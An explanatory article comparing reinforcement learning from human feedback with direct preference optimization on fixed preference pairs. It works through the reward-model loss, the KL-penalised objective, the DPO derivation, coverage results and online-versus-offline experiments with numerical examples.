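# What reinforcement learning from human feedback adds to training on fixed preference pairs

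## What are preference pairs, and what does RLHF do with them?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. A developer shows people two answers to the same request, records which one they think is better, and trains a second network, the reward model, to predict such choices. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores each one, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Most people first encountered RLHF through ChatGPT, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) attributes ChatGPT's success to it.

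Since 2023, developers have also been able to use direct preference optimization (DPO), which takes fewer steps than RLHF. It trains the language model directly on the recorded judgements, without a reward model and, in its plain form, without generating new answers. Whether RLHF is worth the extra steps depends on which of its parts produce its benefits.

### One pair, and the model that learns from it

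A preference pair is one prompt with two answers, one marked as better. Suppose a woman writes that her father, who has dementia, has locked himself in the bathroom, and asks how to open the door from outside. Answer A explains that many bathroom locks have a slot on the outer side that can be turned with a coin, and adds that she should call the emergency services if he does not respond. Answer B is a one-line refusal to explain how to get past a lock. Most labellers (the people, usually paid contractors, who judge the answers) would presumably mark A. If she had asked about a neighbour's front door instead, many of them would mark the refusal. The mark applies to one prompt and comes without a reason, so the data doesn't show whether A won because it was useful or because it was longer.

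Developers collect comparisons because people find them easy to make. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, found that people compare two things more consistently than they assign absolute scores. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, collected comparisons faster by having labellers rank four to nine answers at once; a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. Their labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Preference pairs are therefore noisy, and developers model them with probabilities.

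The model being trained is called the policy, which in reinforcement learning means a rule for choosing actions. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain how a language model fits this definition in their survey, *Large Language Model Post-Training*. The model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The situation is the prompt and the text so far, and the action is the next token. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer, so for any prompt the policy is a probability distribution over answers. On the bathroom prompt, it might produce something like answer A in seven samples out of ten and something like answer B in the other three. Preference training is an attempt to shift those odds.

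Before any preference training, developers usually put the model through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which teaches it to imitate example answers. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts for this stage. Developers then keep two copies of the resulting model. One, the policy, continues training. The other, the reference model, stays frozen so that developers can measure how far the policy has moved from it. Lambert explains that imitation alone falls short because SFT pushes the model token by token towards one given text, while preference training works on whole answers and also supplies examples of what to avoid.

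Preference training is now one of several stages that follow a model's initial training on a large body of text. Lambert distinguishes three: supervised fine-tuning (SFT); preference fine-tuning, which mostly shapes style and other qualities that are hard to quantify; and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which is used for tasks such as mathematics where a program can check the answer. A current commercial model has usually been through all of these, so an outsider can rarely trace a given behavior to the preference data. The useful evidence therefore comes from experiments that hold the other stages fixed.

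### From choices to scores

To turn choices into scores, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way of analysing paired comparisons. It gives each answer a single number, r, and makes the chance that a person prefers one answer to another depend on the gap between their numbers:

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

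If answer A scores 2.0 and answer B scores 0.6, the gap is 1.4, and the sigmoid of 1.4 is about 0.80. This predicts that about four in five labellers will choose A. Equal scores give 0.5. Scores of 12.0 and 10.6 would also give 0.80, because only the gap matters. The scale has no natural zero, so developers set one by convention. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, shifted all scores so that the answers their labellers had written averaged zero. Christiano and colleagues compare the scheme to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other.

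The reward model is typically a copy of the SFT model with a new final layer, which puts out one number for a prompt and its answer where the original put out probabilities for the next token. For each preference pair the training program computes

loss = −log sigmoid(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

and adjusts the network to bring the average loss down. With the scores above, the loss on the bathroom pair is 0.22 if the labeller chose A. If the labeller chose B it is 1.62, so a confident prediction that turns out wrong costs far more than a correct one saves, and it produces a stronger correction. Ouyang and colleagues checked how well the result carries over to new people. They split their labellers into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. Their reward models predicted 72.4% of the choices of labellers in the training groups and 69.6% of the choices of those left out. Both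 figures are close to the rate at which the labellers agreed among themselves, which suggests that such a network predicts a labeller's choice roughly as well as a colleague would.

Real labellers do not fit the formula exactly. It implies that people almost never err when the gap is wide, and Christiano and colleagues corrected for this by assuming a 10% chance that a person answers at random. The formula also puts every answer on one scale, so if A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, then A must tend to beat C. Yet a group whose members value different things can produce a majority for A over B, for B over C and for C over A. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) call the formula unreasonable for judgements pooled across raters, but still use it for most of their analysis. The objection does not favour either route, because *Direct Preference Optimization*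 (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced DPO, starts from the same formula.

### One step of RLHF

Once the developer has a reward model, they can use it to train the policy. Most early work used proximal policy optimization (PPO). A single PPO step runs as follows (the numbers are invented).

1. The training program draws a prompt from a file. The prompts need no answers and no labels. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 of them, all from users of OpenAI's programming interface.
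2. The policy writes an answer.
3. The reward model scores the finished answer, at 2.0 say. It gives no marks for parts of an answer along the way.
4. The program subtracts a penalty for drift. Suppose the policy gives this answer a log-probability of −40 and the reference model gives it −45. The difference of 5 means that the policy is now about 150 times likelier than the reference model to write it. The program multiplies the difference by a small constant, β. With β at 0.1 the penalty is 0.5, and the net reward is 1.5.
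5. PPO compares the net reward with the reward that a further network, the value function, estimated in advance. If the answer did better than expected, PPO makes its tokens somewhat more probable; if worse, less probable. It also limits the size of each change.

In practice the program handles many prompts at once and repeats the cycle thousands of times. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) points out that SFT can only pull the model towards a text, while an update like the one in step 5 also pushes it away from its own answers that scored badly. If the policy happens to refuse the woman at the bathroom door, and the reward model gives the refusal a low score, refusals to prompts like hers become rarer.

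Written as one line, the loop tries to maximise

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(policy ‖ reference model)

where x is a prompt from the file and y is an answer that the policy writes to it. The first term is the average score. The second contains the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's distribution over answers has moved from the reference model's; it is the average, over the policy's own answers, of the log-probability difference in step 4, and it is zero when the two models are identical. The constant β sets the price of moving. At a very high price the policy hardly changes. At a price of zero it is free to chase the score wherever the score leads, including past the point where real quality starts to fall, which researchers call over-optimisation.

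*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon and colleagues, 2020) gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single type of high-scoring answer, and it keeps the answers close to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores are somewhat reliable. Ouyang and colleagues added a third term to the objective, which rewards the policy for assigning high probability to text from its original training. RLHF had made their models worse on several public language benchmarks, and the extra term reversed much of that decline without making labellers like the answers less.

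DPO trains on the recorded pairs without the loop. It raises the probability of each preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with both probabilities measured relative to the reference model's. Rafailov and colleagues justify this with an algebraic link between a reward function and its optimal policy, which lets a single network serve as both.

### Three things that RLHF may add

The two averages in the procedure above are taken over different data. The reward model trains on a fixed file of pairs, whereas the policy trains on the answers it currently writes (on-policy answers), which change with every update. A developer may also ask the labellers to judge some of the newer answers partway through. RLHF as practised may therefore differ from training on static pairs (a set collected once and not renewed) in up to three ways: it has a separate reward model, it uses on-policy answers,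 and it may add new human labels.

In *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, Gao, Song and colleagues (2024) use "on-policy" only for answers from the model as it stands at that moment of training. Answers from another model are off-policy, and so are answers that the same model wrote before its latest updates. By that standard, fixed pairs differ in how soon they become off-policy. The DPO recipe of Rafailov and colleagues begins with pairs of answers from the reference model, which is also where the policy starts, so the data match the policy well at first and less well later. However, Rafailov and colleagues expect developers to want to reuse public preference datasets, whose answers may come from a model that writes quite differently. Zhao and colleagues separate the question of which model wrote the answers from whether data collection continues during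 training, which is what "online" and "offline" describe in the older usage of reinforcement learning. People often confuse these two distinctions.

DPO can train on fixed or newly generated preference pairs. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) describes it as using a static dataset with no sampling during training, which is the usual practice, while *Alignment through Meta-Weighted Online Sampling* (2025) notes that the same loss works on pairs that the policy generates. Gao and colleagues treat the source of the answers, the source of the feedback and the algorithm as separate choices. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a recipe for one such combination, online DPO. The current policy writes several answers to each prompt, a reward model scores them, the best and the worst become a new preference pair, and the program applies the DPO loss to that pair before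 generating again. Iterative DPO is similar but works in rounds, each with a new batch of pairs from the latest model. Plain DPO with a fixed dataset remains common because human feedback, as *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) remarks, is expensive and slow to gather.

Five set-ups cover most of what developers and researchers do.

| Set-up | Separate reward model | On-policy answers | New human labels |
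|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on static pairs | No | No | No |
| PPO with a fixed reward model | Yes | Yes | No |
| Iterative DPO, labelled by a reward model | Yes | Yes, renewed each round | No |
| Iterative DPO, labelled by people | No | Yes, renewed each round | Yes |
| PPO with a regularly retrained reward model | Yes | Yes | Yes |

PPO with a fixed reward model uses no more human judgements than DPO on the same preference pairs. The policy produces new answers throughout training, but a reward model trained on the original pairs scores them, not people. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* accordingly classes this kind of training as offline reinforcement learning, even though the answers are new. Swamy and colleagues use information theory to argue that passing the data through a reward model can only lose information, and that sampling from the policy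 cannot create any. If PPO with a fixed reward model beats DPO, it must therefore make better use of the same judgements.

The two methods have equal data only if both start from the same pairs. A developer who downloads a reward model, or has a stronger language model pick the better answer, adds judgements from outside those pairs. If an experiment does this for only one method, that method gets extra data.

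It also matters which rows an experiment compares. DPO on static pairs and PPO with a fixed reward model differ in two columns as well as in algorithm, so if PPO does better, any of these differences could be the cause. PPO and iterative DPO with the same fixed reward model match in every column, so a gap between them suggests that the cause is the algorithm or how often new answers are generated, which is every step in PPO and once a round in iterative DPO. On-policy answers cannot be the only addition, because a new answer is useless for training until someone or something has judged it. Either of the other two additions can be made alone. A developer can use a reward model to re-rank old answers, or pay for more labels on answers that another model wrote.

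### How the method developed

The four papers that established these methods came to rely less on new human labels collected during training. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, trained simulated robots and Atari players on people's choices between video clips one or two seconds long. A simulated hopping robot learned backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour to make. People kept comparing clips while the agents trained, and runs that gathered all the comparisons at the start did poorly. In 2020 Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts, and collected labels in large batches between rounds of retraining to improve their quality. People preferred their 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times larger that had only imitated examples. Two years later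 Ouyang and colleagues extended the method to general instructions, and labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. They describe a cycle in which new comparisons are used to train a new reward model and then a new policy, but most of their comparisons came from SFT models, before any reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues dropped the cycle in 2023. They reported that DPO on a fixed set of comparisons did at least as well as PPO on sentiment control, summarisation and single-turn dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters.

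## Should fixed pairs and a reward model lead to the same behaviour?

In theory, DPO on a fixed set of pairs and RLHF with a reward model trained on the same pairs can produce the same policy. Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO from the RLHF objective without approximation. But the derivation depends on conditions that real training does not meet, chiefly that the pairs determine the value of every answer the model might give. In practice, the two methods can therefore produce different policies, and neither is always better.

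### From the RLHF objective to the DPO loss

For a single prompt x, write r for the score, π for the policy and π_ref for the reference model. The quantity that RLHF maximises is then

average over the policy's answers y of [ r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ]

If the policy could be any probability distribution at all, the best one would have an exact formula:

π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

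To get π\*, the reference model's probability for each answer is multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the score. Dividing by Z(x), the sum of these products over all answers, makes the probabilities add up to one. No other policy can do better, because the objective for any policy π equals β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π\*). The first term doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when π and π\* are identical.

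If the bathroom prompt had only two possible answers, A and B, the reference model might give them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. Let their scores be 2.0 and 0.6, and let β be 1. Multiplying each probability by exp(score/β) gives 5.17 and 0.55, which add up to a Z of 5.72. The best policy divides each product by Z, so it gives A a probability of 0.904 and B 0.096.

For a real language model nobody can compute Z(x), because the sum runs over every possible text. RLHF avoids the problem by sampling answers and adjusting the policy a little at a time. DPO avoids it by turning the formula round, so that it expresses the reward in terms of the policy:

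r(x, y) = β log( π\*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

In the example, the log-ratio of the best policy's probability to the reference model's is 0.256 for A and −1.144 for B. Adding log Z, which is 1.744, recovers the scores of 2.0 and 0.6.

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the gap between two scores for the same prompt. Since log Z(x) is the same for both answers, it cancels: 0.256 − (−1.144) is 1.4, exactly the gap between 2.0 and 0.6. The last step is to put the policy in training in the place of π\* and insert the log-ratios into the loss that trains a reward model. The result is the DPO loss:

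loss = −log sigmoid( β log( π(preferred|x) / π_ref(preferred|x) ) − β log( π(rejected|x) / π_ref(rejected|x) ) )

The policy now also serves as a reward model. Its score for an answer, called the implicit reward, is β times the log-ratio. At the start of training the policy equals the reference model, so all the log-ratios are zero and the loss on every pair is log 2, or about 0.69. Each update gives more weight to pairs that the implicit reward ranks in the wrong order. When Rafailov and colleagues left out this weighting, the language model could degenerate.

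In principle, dropping Z(x) loses nothing. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two reward functions that differ only by an amount fixed for each prompt predict the same choices and have the same best policy. They also prove that, under mild assumptions, every reward function has an equivalent that is a log-ratio.

### What the shared optimum requires

The derivation guarantees that DPO and RLHF have the same optimum if:

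- people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula for some true reward;
- the reward model can represent that reward, and the policy can represent the best policy for it;
- the pairs are numerous and varied enough to fix the relative score of every answer that the policy could give;
- both training procedures find the exact optimum, with the same β and the same reference model.

Both methods are affected if the Bradley–Terry condition fails, but the condition on the pairs is a bigger problem. In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) point out that the usual claim of equivalence requires the implicit reward to be correct for every answer to every prompt. Training on examples can at best make it correct on average, over answers like those in the data. A language model can write an enormous number of answers unlike any in the data, and the pairs provide little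 information about them.

### Answers that no pair mentions

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* that this gap in the data leaves DPO with more possible outcomes than PPO. Their Theorem 4.1 shows that any policy produced by fitting a reward model to the pairs and then maximising its penalised score exactly also minimises the DPO loss, but that PPO cannot produce some of the policies that minimise the DPO loss.

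The first half of the theorem follows from the derivation above. The reward model's loss and the DPO loss have the same lowest value, because any policy defines a set of scores and any set of scores defines a policy. If a reward model reaches that value, the best policy for it reaches the same value on the DPO loss. DPO is therefore no better protected than PPO against mistakes about unfamiliar answers. If a reward model fitted to the pairs overrates some answer and PPO exploits the error, DPO could produce the same policy.

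Xu and colleagues use an example with three possible answers to show that DPO and PPO can end at different policies. The reference model gives the answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the data consist of a single pair in which answer 1 beats answer 2. If the policy gives answer 1 probability a and answer 2 probability b, the DPO loss is log(1 + (b/a)^β), which is lowest when b is zero, for any positive a. DPO may therefore end at (0.1, 0, 0.9), with most of the probability on an answer that nobody has judged. PPO ends at (1, 0, 0). Answer 3 stays at zero because the best policy multiplies the reference model's probabilities, and the reference model gives answer 3 a probability of zero.

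The example is extreme because it gives one answer a probability of exactly zero, which a language model never does, and because answer 1 wins every comparison, which requires an infinite gap between the scores. Song and colleagues consider that assumption unnatural. In a less extreme version, the reference model gives the three answers probabilities of 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01, answer 1 beats answer 2 in 80% of comparisons, and β is 1. The table shows what each method allows.

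| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.010 |
| DPO, one minimiser | 0.800 | 0.200 | 0.000 |
| DPO, another minimiser | 0.400 | 0.100 | 0.500 |
| RLHF, if the reward model scores answer 3 like answer 2 | 0.797 | 0.199 | 0.004 |
| RLHF, if it wrongly scores answer 3 three points higher | 0.740 | 0.185 | 0.075 |

Both DPO policies have the same loss, because the loss depends only on the ratio of answer 1's probability to answer 2's, which is 4 in each. RLHF has a single optimum once the reward model is fixed, but the data don't determine the score of answer 3. If the reward model gives answer 3 the same score as answer 2, answer 3 becomes rarer. If the reward model overrates answer 3 by 3 points, its probability rises to 0.075, more than seven times the reference level. The probability would reach 0.5 only if the reward model overrated answer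 3 by about 5.5 points.

So the KL penalty limits the damage from a bad score but doesn't remove it, and the limit depends on β. At β = 0.1, the same 3-point error would give answer 3 more than 99.99% of the probability. Concluding from the counterexample that RLHF is safe from unfamiliar answers therefore requires assuming a strong penalty or a good reward model.

The counterexample is also limited as evidence against DPO, because it shows only where training could end. DPO starts from the reference model. If each of the three answers had its own independent parameter and training used plain gradient descent, training on the pair would raise the parameter for answer 1, lower the one for answer 2 by the same amount and leave the third unchanged. The policy would then end at about (0.794, 0.198, 0.008), close to the good RLHF outcome. In a neural network, however, the answers share parameters,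 so an update aimed at one answer also affects others.

Xu and colleagues tested this with small neural networks, using eight prompts with eight possible answers each. The preference pairs covered only some of the answers. DPO raised the probability of one answer outside the data from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated answers outside the data, but the penalty kept PPO from favouring them, and PPO found the best policy. The example shows that the problem can occur in practice, but it is too small to show how often it occurs in a model with billions of parameters.

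### How much the pairs have to cover

Song and colleagues turned the question about missing answers into a condition on the data. They assume that the pairs come from the reference model and ask how much likelier another policy could make any given answer. Global coverage means that there is a number C such that, for every possible policy π, every prompt and every answer,

π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ≤ C

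"Every possible policy" includes one that always gives the same answer, so C must be at least 1 divided by the smallest probability that the reference model gives to any answer. C is 100 in the softer example, while no value of C is large enough in the counterexample of Xu and colleagues.

If global coverage holds, DPO's shortfall from the best policy is guaranteed to be at most of the order of C × √ε, where ε is the average squared error of the implicit reward on the reference model's answers. If it fails, there is no guarantee. Song and colleagues prove this with an example of three answers, of which the reference model only ever gives two. Suppose the implicit reward is too low by 0.01 on both of these, at β = 1. This small error makes their probabilities add up to only 0.99, and the missing 1% goes to the third answer. Since the reference model never gives that answer, the KL divergence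 is infinite. They prove a similar result for identity preference optimization (IPO), a relative of DPO with a different loss.

RLHF needs only local coverage, in which the same inequality holds for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model. This suffices because RLHF penalises divergence measured on the policy's own answers, whereas the DPO loss constrains the policy only on the answers in the pairs. If the reward model's scores always lie between −R and R, the optimal RLHF policy has a KL divergence of at most 2R/β from the reference model. Its shortfall is again of the order of C × √ε, where C is now the smaller constant for nearby policies and ε is the reward model's error.

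Without the bound on the scores, a reward model could give the third answer an infinite score, and RLHF would fail in the same way as DPO. Song and colleagues defend assuming a bound by arguing that developers routinely clip or normalise scores, while the log-ratio in DPO has no natural limit.

For language models, the result is more useful for explaining how the methods differ than for predicting how well they perform. A language model gives every answer some probability, so global coverage always holds, but with an extremely large C. The answer in the earlier PPO example had a log-probability of −45 under the reference model, which alone puts C above 10^19. Multiplying a guarantee by a number that large makes it useless, yet DPO often works. The RLHF guarantee can also be useless. With scores between −3 and 3, the ceiling on the KL divergence is 6 at β = 1 but 60 at β = 0.1, and Song and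 colleagues note that C can grow exponentially with that ceiling.

DPO often succeeds because answers resemble one another. Song and colleagues simulated 100 answers, each described by 16 numerical features, and collected 10,000 preference pairs on 50 of them. The best answer was among the other 50. Both DPO and online reinforcement learning raised the probability of that unseen answer, even as the probability of the preferred answers in the data fell. This fall, known as likelihood displacement, is therefore not always harmful. In a further simulation, 500 answers had no features in common, and DPO had pairs on half of them. The average probability of the other half rose, although the data contained no evidence in their favour.

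Song and colleagues also use the theory to propose a fix, which they call hybrid preference optimization (HyPO). It applies the DPO loss to the fixed pairs and adds a KL penalty computed on new answers that the policy generates. These answers serve only to measure how far the policy has drifted from the reference model. That measurement requires only the two models' probabilities for each answer, so HyPO needs no reward model and no new labels.

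On a summarisation task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, GPT-4 preferred 50.5% of the summaries from HyPO and 44.4% of those from DPO, and HyPO's KL divergence was lower (49 against 69). HyPO also improved on DPO with a 1.4-billion-parameter model. The results were less clear for an 8-billion-parameter chat model. HyPO beat DPO on two chat benchmarks, but on one of them, MT-Bench, it only matched the model's score before this training (8.09 against 8.10). PPO still did better than HyPO on summarisation, and Song and colleagues conclude that their theory may not explain everything that online RLHF adds. They suggest that one possible reason is that a separate reward model generalises better.

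Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2024) address the same weakness in *Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment* by collecting new labels. Despite the similar name, their method is different because it trains at each step on newly labelled answers from the policy and a sample of the old pairs. They prove that, for a simplified class of problems, this mixture needs fewer labels than either old pairs or new ones alone.

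### When a network cannot represent the truth

If one of the networks were too limited, the two methods would not perform equally well even with unlimited data on every answer. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, work out which method performs better in each case, assuming infinite data and perfect optimisation. They measure performance as the true reward minus the usual KL penalty.

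| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Policy can represent the best policy | Equal | DPO at least as good |
| Policy cannot | RLHF at least as good | Either may win |

One small example explains both lopsided cases. There are again three answers. Answers 1 and 2 each have a true reward of 1, and answer 3 has a true reward of 0. The reference model gives each answer a probability of one third.

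Suppose first that the policy is too limited. Whatever its parameters, the log-probability of answer 3 must lie exactly halfway between those of answers 1 and 2. The policy can then make answer 3 rare only by heavily favouring one of the good answers over the other. DPO fits the policy to the observed choices, and people choose equally often between answers 1 and 2, so favouring either one raises its loss. It therefore leaves each answer at one third, however bad answer 3 is. RLHF instead maximises the correct scores, and at β = 0.1 it puts nearly all the probability on one good answer. This scores about 0.89 on the measure of Shi and colleagues, against 0.67 for equal probabilities, but the other good answer almost disappears.

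Suppose instead that the policy is unrestricted and the same restriction applies to the reward model, so its score for answer 3 must be the average of its scores for answers 1 and 2. Those two answers are equally good, so the reward model gives them equal scores and must give answer 3 the same score. No policy then earns more reward than another, and RLHF stays at the reference model. DPO does not use this reward model, and it finds the best policy, which has a value of about 0.96.

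When neither the reward model nor the policy is adequate, the result depends on how they fall short. If they can express exactly the same set of scores, DPO and RLHF end at the same policy, as Swamy and colleagues had already proved. Online DPO can then beat both, because it fits its scores to the policy's current answers rather than the reference model's. If the reward model is adequate and only the policy is too limited, Shi and colleagues show that online DPO can still fall short of RLHF, even with a sampling scheme designed to close the gap.

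Shi and colleagues argue that, in practice, the policy usually has the harder job. A reward model scores a finished answer, but a policy writes one token at a time, so the right probability for opening with "Sorry" depends on the scores of all the answers that could follow and on how likely the reference model is to write each of them. A simple reward can therefore require a complicated policy. On the other hand, developers sometimes use a reward model much smaller than the policy. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, paired a reward model of 6 billion parameters with a policy of 175 billion. If a small or badly trained reward model cannot represent the true reward, DPO does at least as well as RLHF when the policy is adequate, and either method may do better when the policy is not. Shi and colleagues suggest that a weak reward model is why DPO beat PPO in one of the original experiments by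 Rafailov and colleagues. That reward model started from GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters, and was trained for only three passes over the data. Shi and colleagues offered this explanation after the result was known, but it is plausible.

Shi and colleagues also tested their predictions on GPT-2 Large, using a dataset of safety judgements. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. RLHF did better than online DPO with the weak policy, and worse with the weak reward model. The strong reward model in these runs was the same network that served as the judge, so RLHF had perfect scores, which no developer with human labels has.

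DPO's harder job brings a further disadvantage when data is limited. Suppose an answer has d features, only k of which affect people's choices, and there are n pairs. Shi and colleagues construct a task with two-token answers in which a reward model can exploit this sparsity to reach an error of order k log(d)/n. DPO's error is at least of order d/n, because its token-by-token calculation mixes the few relevant features with everything the reference model does. With 1,000 features, 10 of which matter, the errors are about 69/n for the reward model and 1,000/n for DPO, ignoring constants.

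Shi and colleagues prove the faster rate only for a fitting method that searches directly for the few relevant features. For the method they describe as computationally efficient, they prove only an error of the order of √(k log(d)/n), which is no better than d/n once n is large enough for their lower bound on DPO to apply. Their experiment still supports the general idea. They trained a separate reward model and a DPO policy from the same GPT-2 model on between 1,000 and 9,000 pairs, and the separate reward model's advantage appeared as the number of pairs fell.

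### A criticism of the objective itself

The comparisons so far take the RLHF objective as the goal and measure how close each method gets to it. Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Preference Optimization*, criticise DPO, IPO and a broad family of similar losses for the policies these losses favour even when training succeeds.

Hu and colleagues define the ideal policy as one that gives answers in proportion to people's preferences. If people choose answer 1 over answer 2 in 80% of comparisons, the ideal policy gives answer 1 four times as often. Suppose the reference model already does this, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. DPO with β = 1 will still move them to about 0.94 and 0.06, because the loss keeps falling as the ratio shifts, until the implicit reward matches the preferences. Hu and colleagues prove that any loss from the family that improves the policy on prompts where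 the reference model is poor must make it worse on prompts where the reference model was already ideal. Tuning β does not solve this. As β approaches zero, DPO moves all the probability onto the most preferred answer, and as β grows, the policy returns to the reference model, in general without passing through the ideal policy.

RLHF also ends at 0.94 and 0.06 in this example, because its best policy multiplies the same reference probabilities by the same exponential factors. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that whether this is a fault depends on the application. A developer who wants variety in a model's stories might want the less popular answer to appear a fifth of the time, but one whose model answers medical questions probably would not.

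Another of their objections applies more specifically to training on static pairs. Many public datasets contain one pair per prompt with one label, so the preferred answer wins 100% of its recorded comparisons. The DPO loss then falls towards zero as the probability of the rejected answer approaches zero, and the policies that minimise the loss do not depend on the reference model, whatever the value of β. This happened in Xu and colleagues' counterexample. In practice the reference model still matters, because training starts from it and developers stop long before the loss reaches its minimum. But it is then the starting point and the stopping time that keep the policy close to the reference model, and β gives less control than the formula suggests.

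Hu and colleagues propose two replacement losses under the name EXPO. One is the sum of two terms. The first fits the policy to the recorded choices using the ratio of its probabilities for the two answers in a pair, without involving the reference model. The second penalises the policy for giving low probability to answers sampled from the reference model. The other loss is a regression that pulls the policy's preference between the two answers towards a weighted average of the human label and the reference model's preference. Neither loss needs a reward model or fresh answers from the policy. In a simulation with three answers and an ideal policy of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, training with EXPO produced that policy, while DPO and IPO put all the probability on the first answer. On a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained on human judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness, both versions of EXPO had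 higher win rates than DPO, with GPT-4 as the judge.

The two versions treat answers outside the pairs differently, as the softer three-answer example shows. The two-term loss would leave answer 3 at exactly its reference-model probability of 0.01, because about one in a hundred samples from the reference model is answer 3. The regression loss depends only on the ratio of answer 1 to answer 2, so (0.8, 0.2, 0) and (0.4, 0.1, 0.5) would again score the same.

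## What does training on the model's own fresh answers add?

Training a model on its own fresh answers usually produces a better policy than training on fixed preference pairs, even without new human judgements. The size of the advantage depends on the task and the loss. Developers can get this advantage without generating new answers at every step. However, fresh answers do not help every training method, and a model can learn little from them about answers it never writes.

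### The same loss on old and new answers

In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024), Tang, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared training on static preference pairs with training on the model's fresh answers, using the same loss for both. They used IPO, a relative of DPO, because it works on pairs from any source, whereas PPO needs on-policy answers.

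Like DPO, IPO compares the log-ratios of the preferred and the rejected answer. Call the difference between them the margin. The loss is then

loss = (β × margin − 1/2)²

The IPO loss reaches zero when the margin equals 1/(2β). At β = 0.1 the target margin is 5, which means the ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the rejected answer's is about 148 times what it was under the reference model. Beyond that point the IPO loss rises, whereas the DPO loss keeps falling as the margin grows. The target shrinks when labellers disagree. If 80% choose answer A and 20% choose answer B, the average loss is lowest at a margin of 3 in favour of A.

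Tang and colleagues planned too many runs to pay for human judgements, so they trained a preference model with 11 billion parameters on human labels and treated its choices as correct. A preference model compares two answers directly, while a reward model scores each one, but it serves the same purpose here. They used this model to relabel the original pairs, and both routes began from the relabelled set.

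For the offline route, the researchers applied IPO to those pairs. For the online route, they first trained a smaller preference model, with 770 million parameters, on the same pairs. The policy, which was the same size, then wrote two answers to each prompt, the preference model picked one, and they applied IPO to the resulting pair.

The large model also judged each trained policy against a strong fixed opponent on 2,048 prompts. Tang and colleagues plotted the win rate against the KL divergence from the SFT model. They treated this divergence as a budget because a policy that has moved further has had more opportunity both to improve and to over-optimise.

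Tang and colleagues ran the comparison on four public datasets, covering summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and Chat Arena, a site where users compare the answers of two chatbots. On all four, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point, whether it was trained on static pairs or fresh answers. But the policies trained on fresh answers generally won more often at the same KL divergence, and they reached a higher peak on every dataset. The difference was larger for summarisation and helpfulness, and smaller for harmlessness and Chat Arena. Extra tuning does not explain the advantage of fresh answers, because they tried several learning rates, values of β and training lengths for the static pairs but only one configuration for the fresh answers.

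The online route added both fresh answers and a separate preference model to label them, but no further judgements from the large model. The headline result doesn't show how much each addition contributed, though the follow-up experiments partly separate their effects.

### Which explanations survived

An online run collects answers from many slightly different policies in succession, so it may simply include a wider range of answers than a fixed dataset. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved every labelled pair from the online run and trained a new policy on them in shuffled order. The new policy still did little better than one trained on the original static pairs, except on Chat Arena, where it came close to the online run.

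This experiment is the most informative in the study because shuffling removed only the match between each answer and the policy that was learning from it at the time. The shuffled pairs kept the small preference model's labels and the variety of the answers, so neither can explain the gap by itself. When Tang and colleagues replayed the pairs in their original order, training reproduced the online run, as it mathematically must. Light shuffling did little harm, and performance dropped only once the answers were well out of order, which suggests that slightly stale answers are good enough.

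To test whether static training only needed better-written pairs, Tang and colleagues had the fully trained online policies write new ones and used the large model to label them. Static training on these pairs improved the policy only slightly over the SFT model, whereas the theory behind IPO predicts a policy better than the one that wrote the data. Tang and colleagues suspect that the prediction fails because it assumes that the policy behind the data has a real chance of writing any possible answer. In practice, a strong policy writes a narrow range of answers, many of which the starting model would hardly ever produce. Learning which of two such answers is better presumably teaches the starting model little about its own answers.

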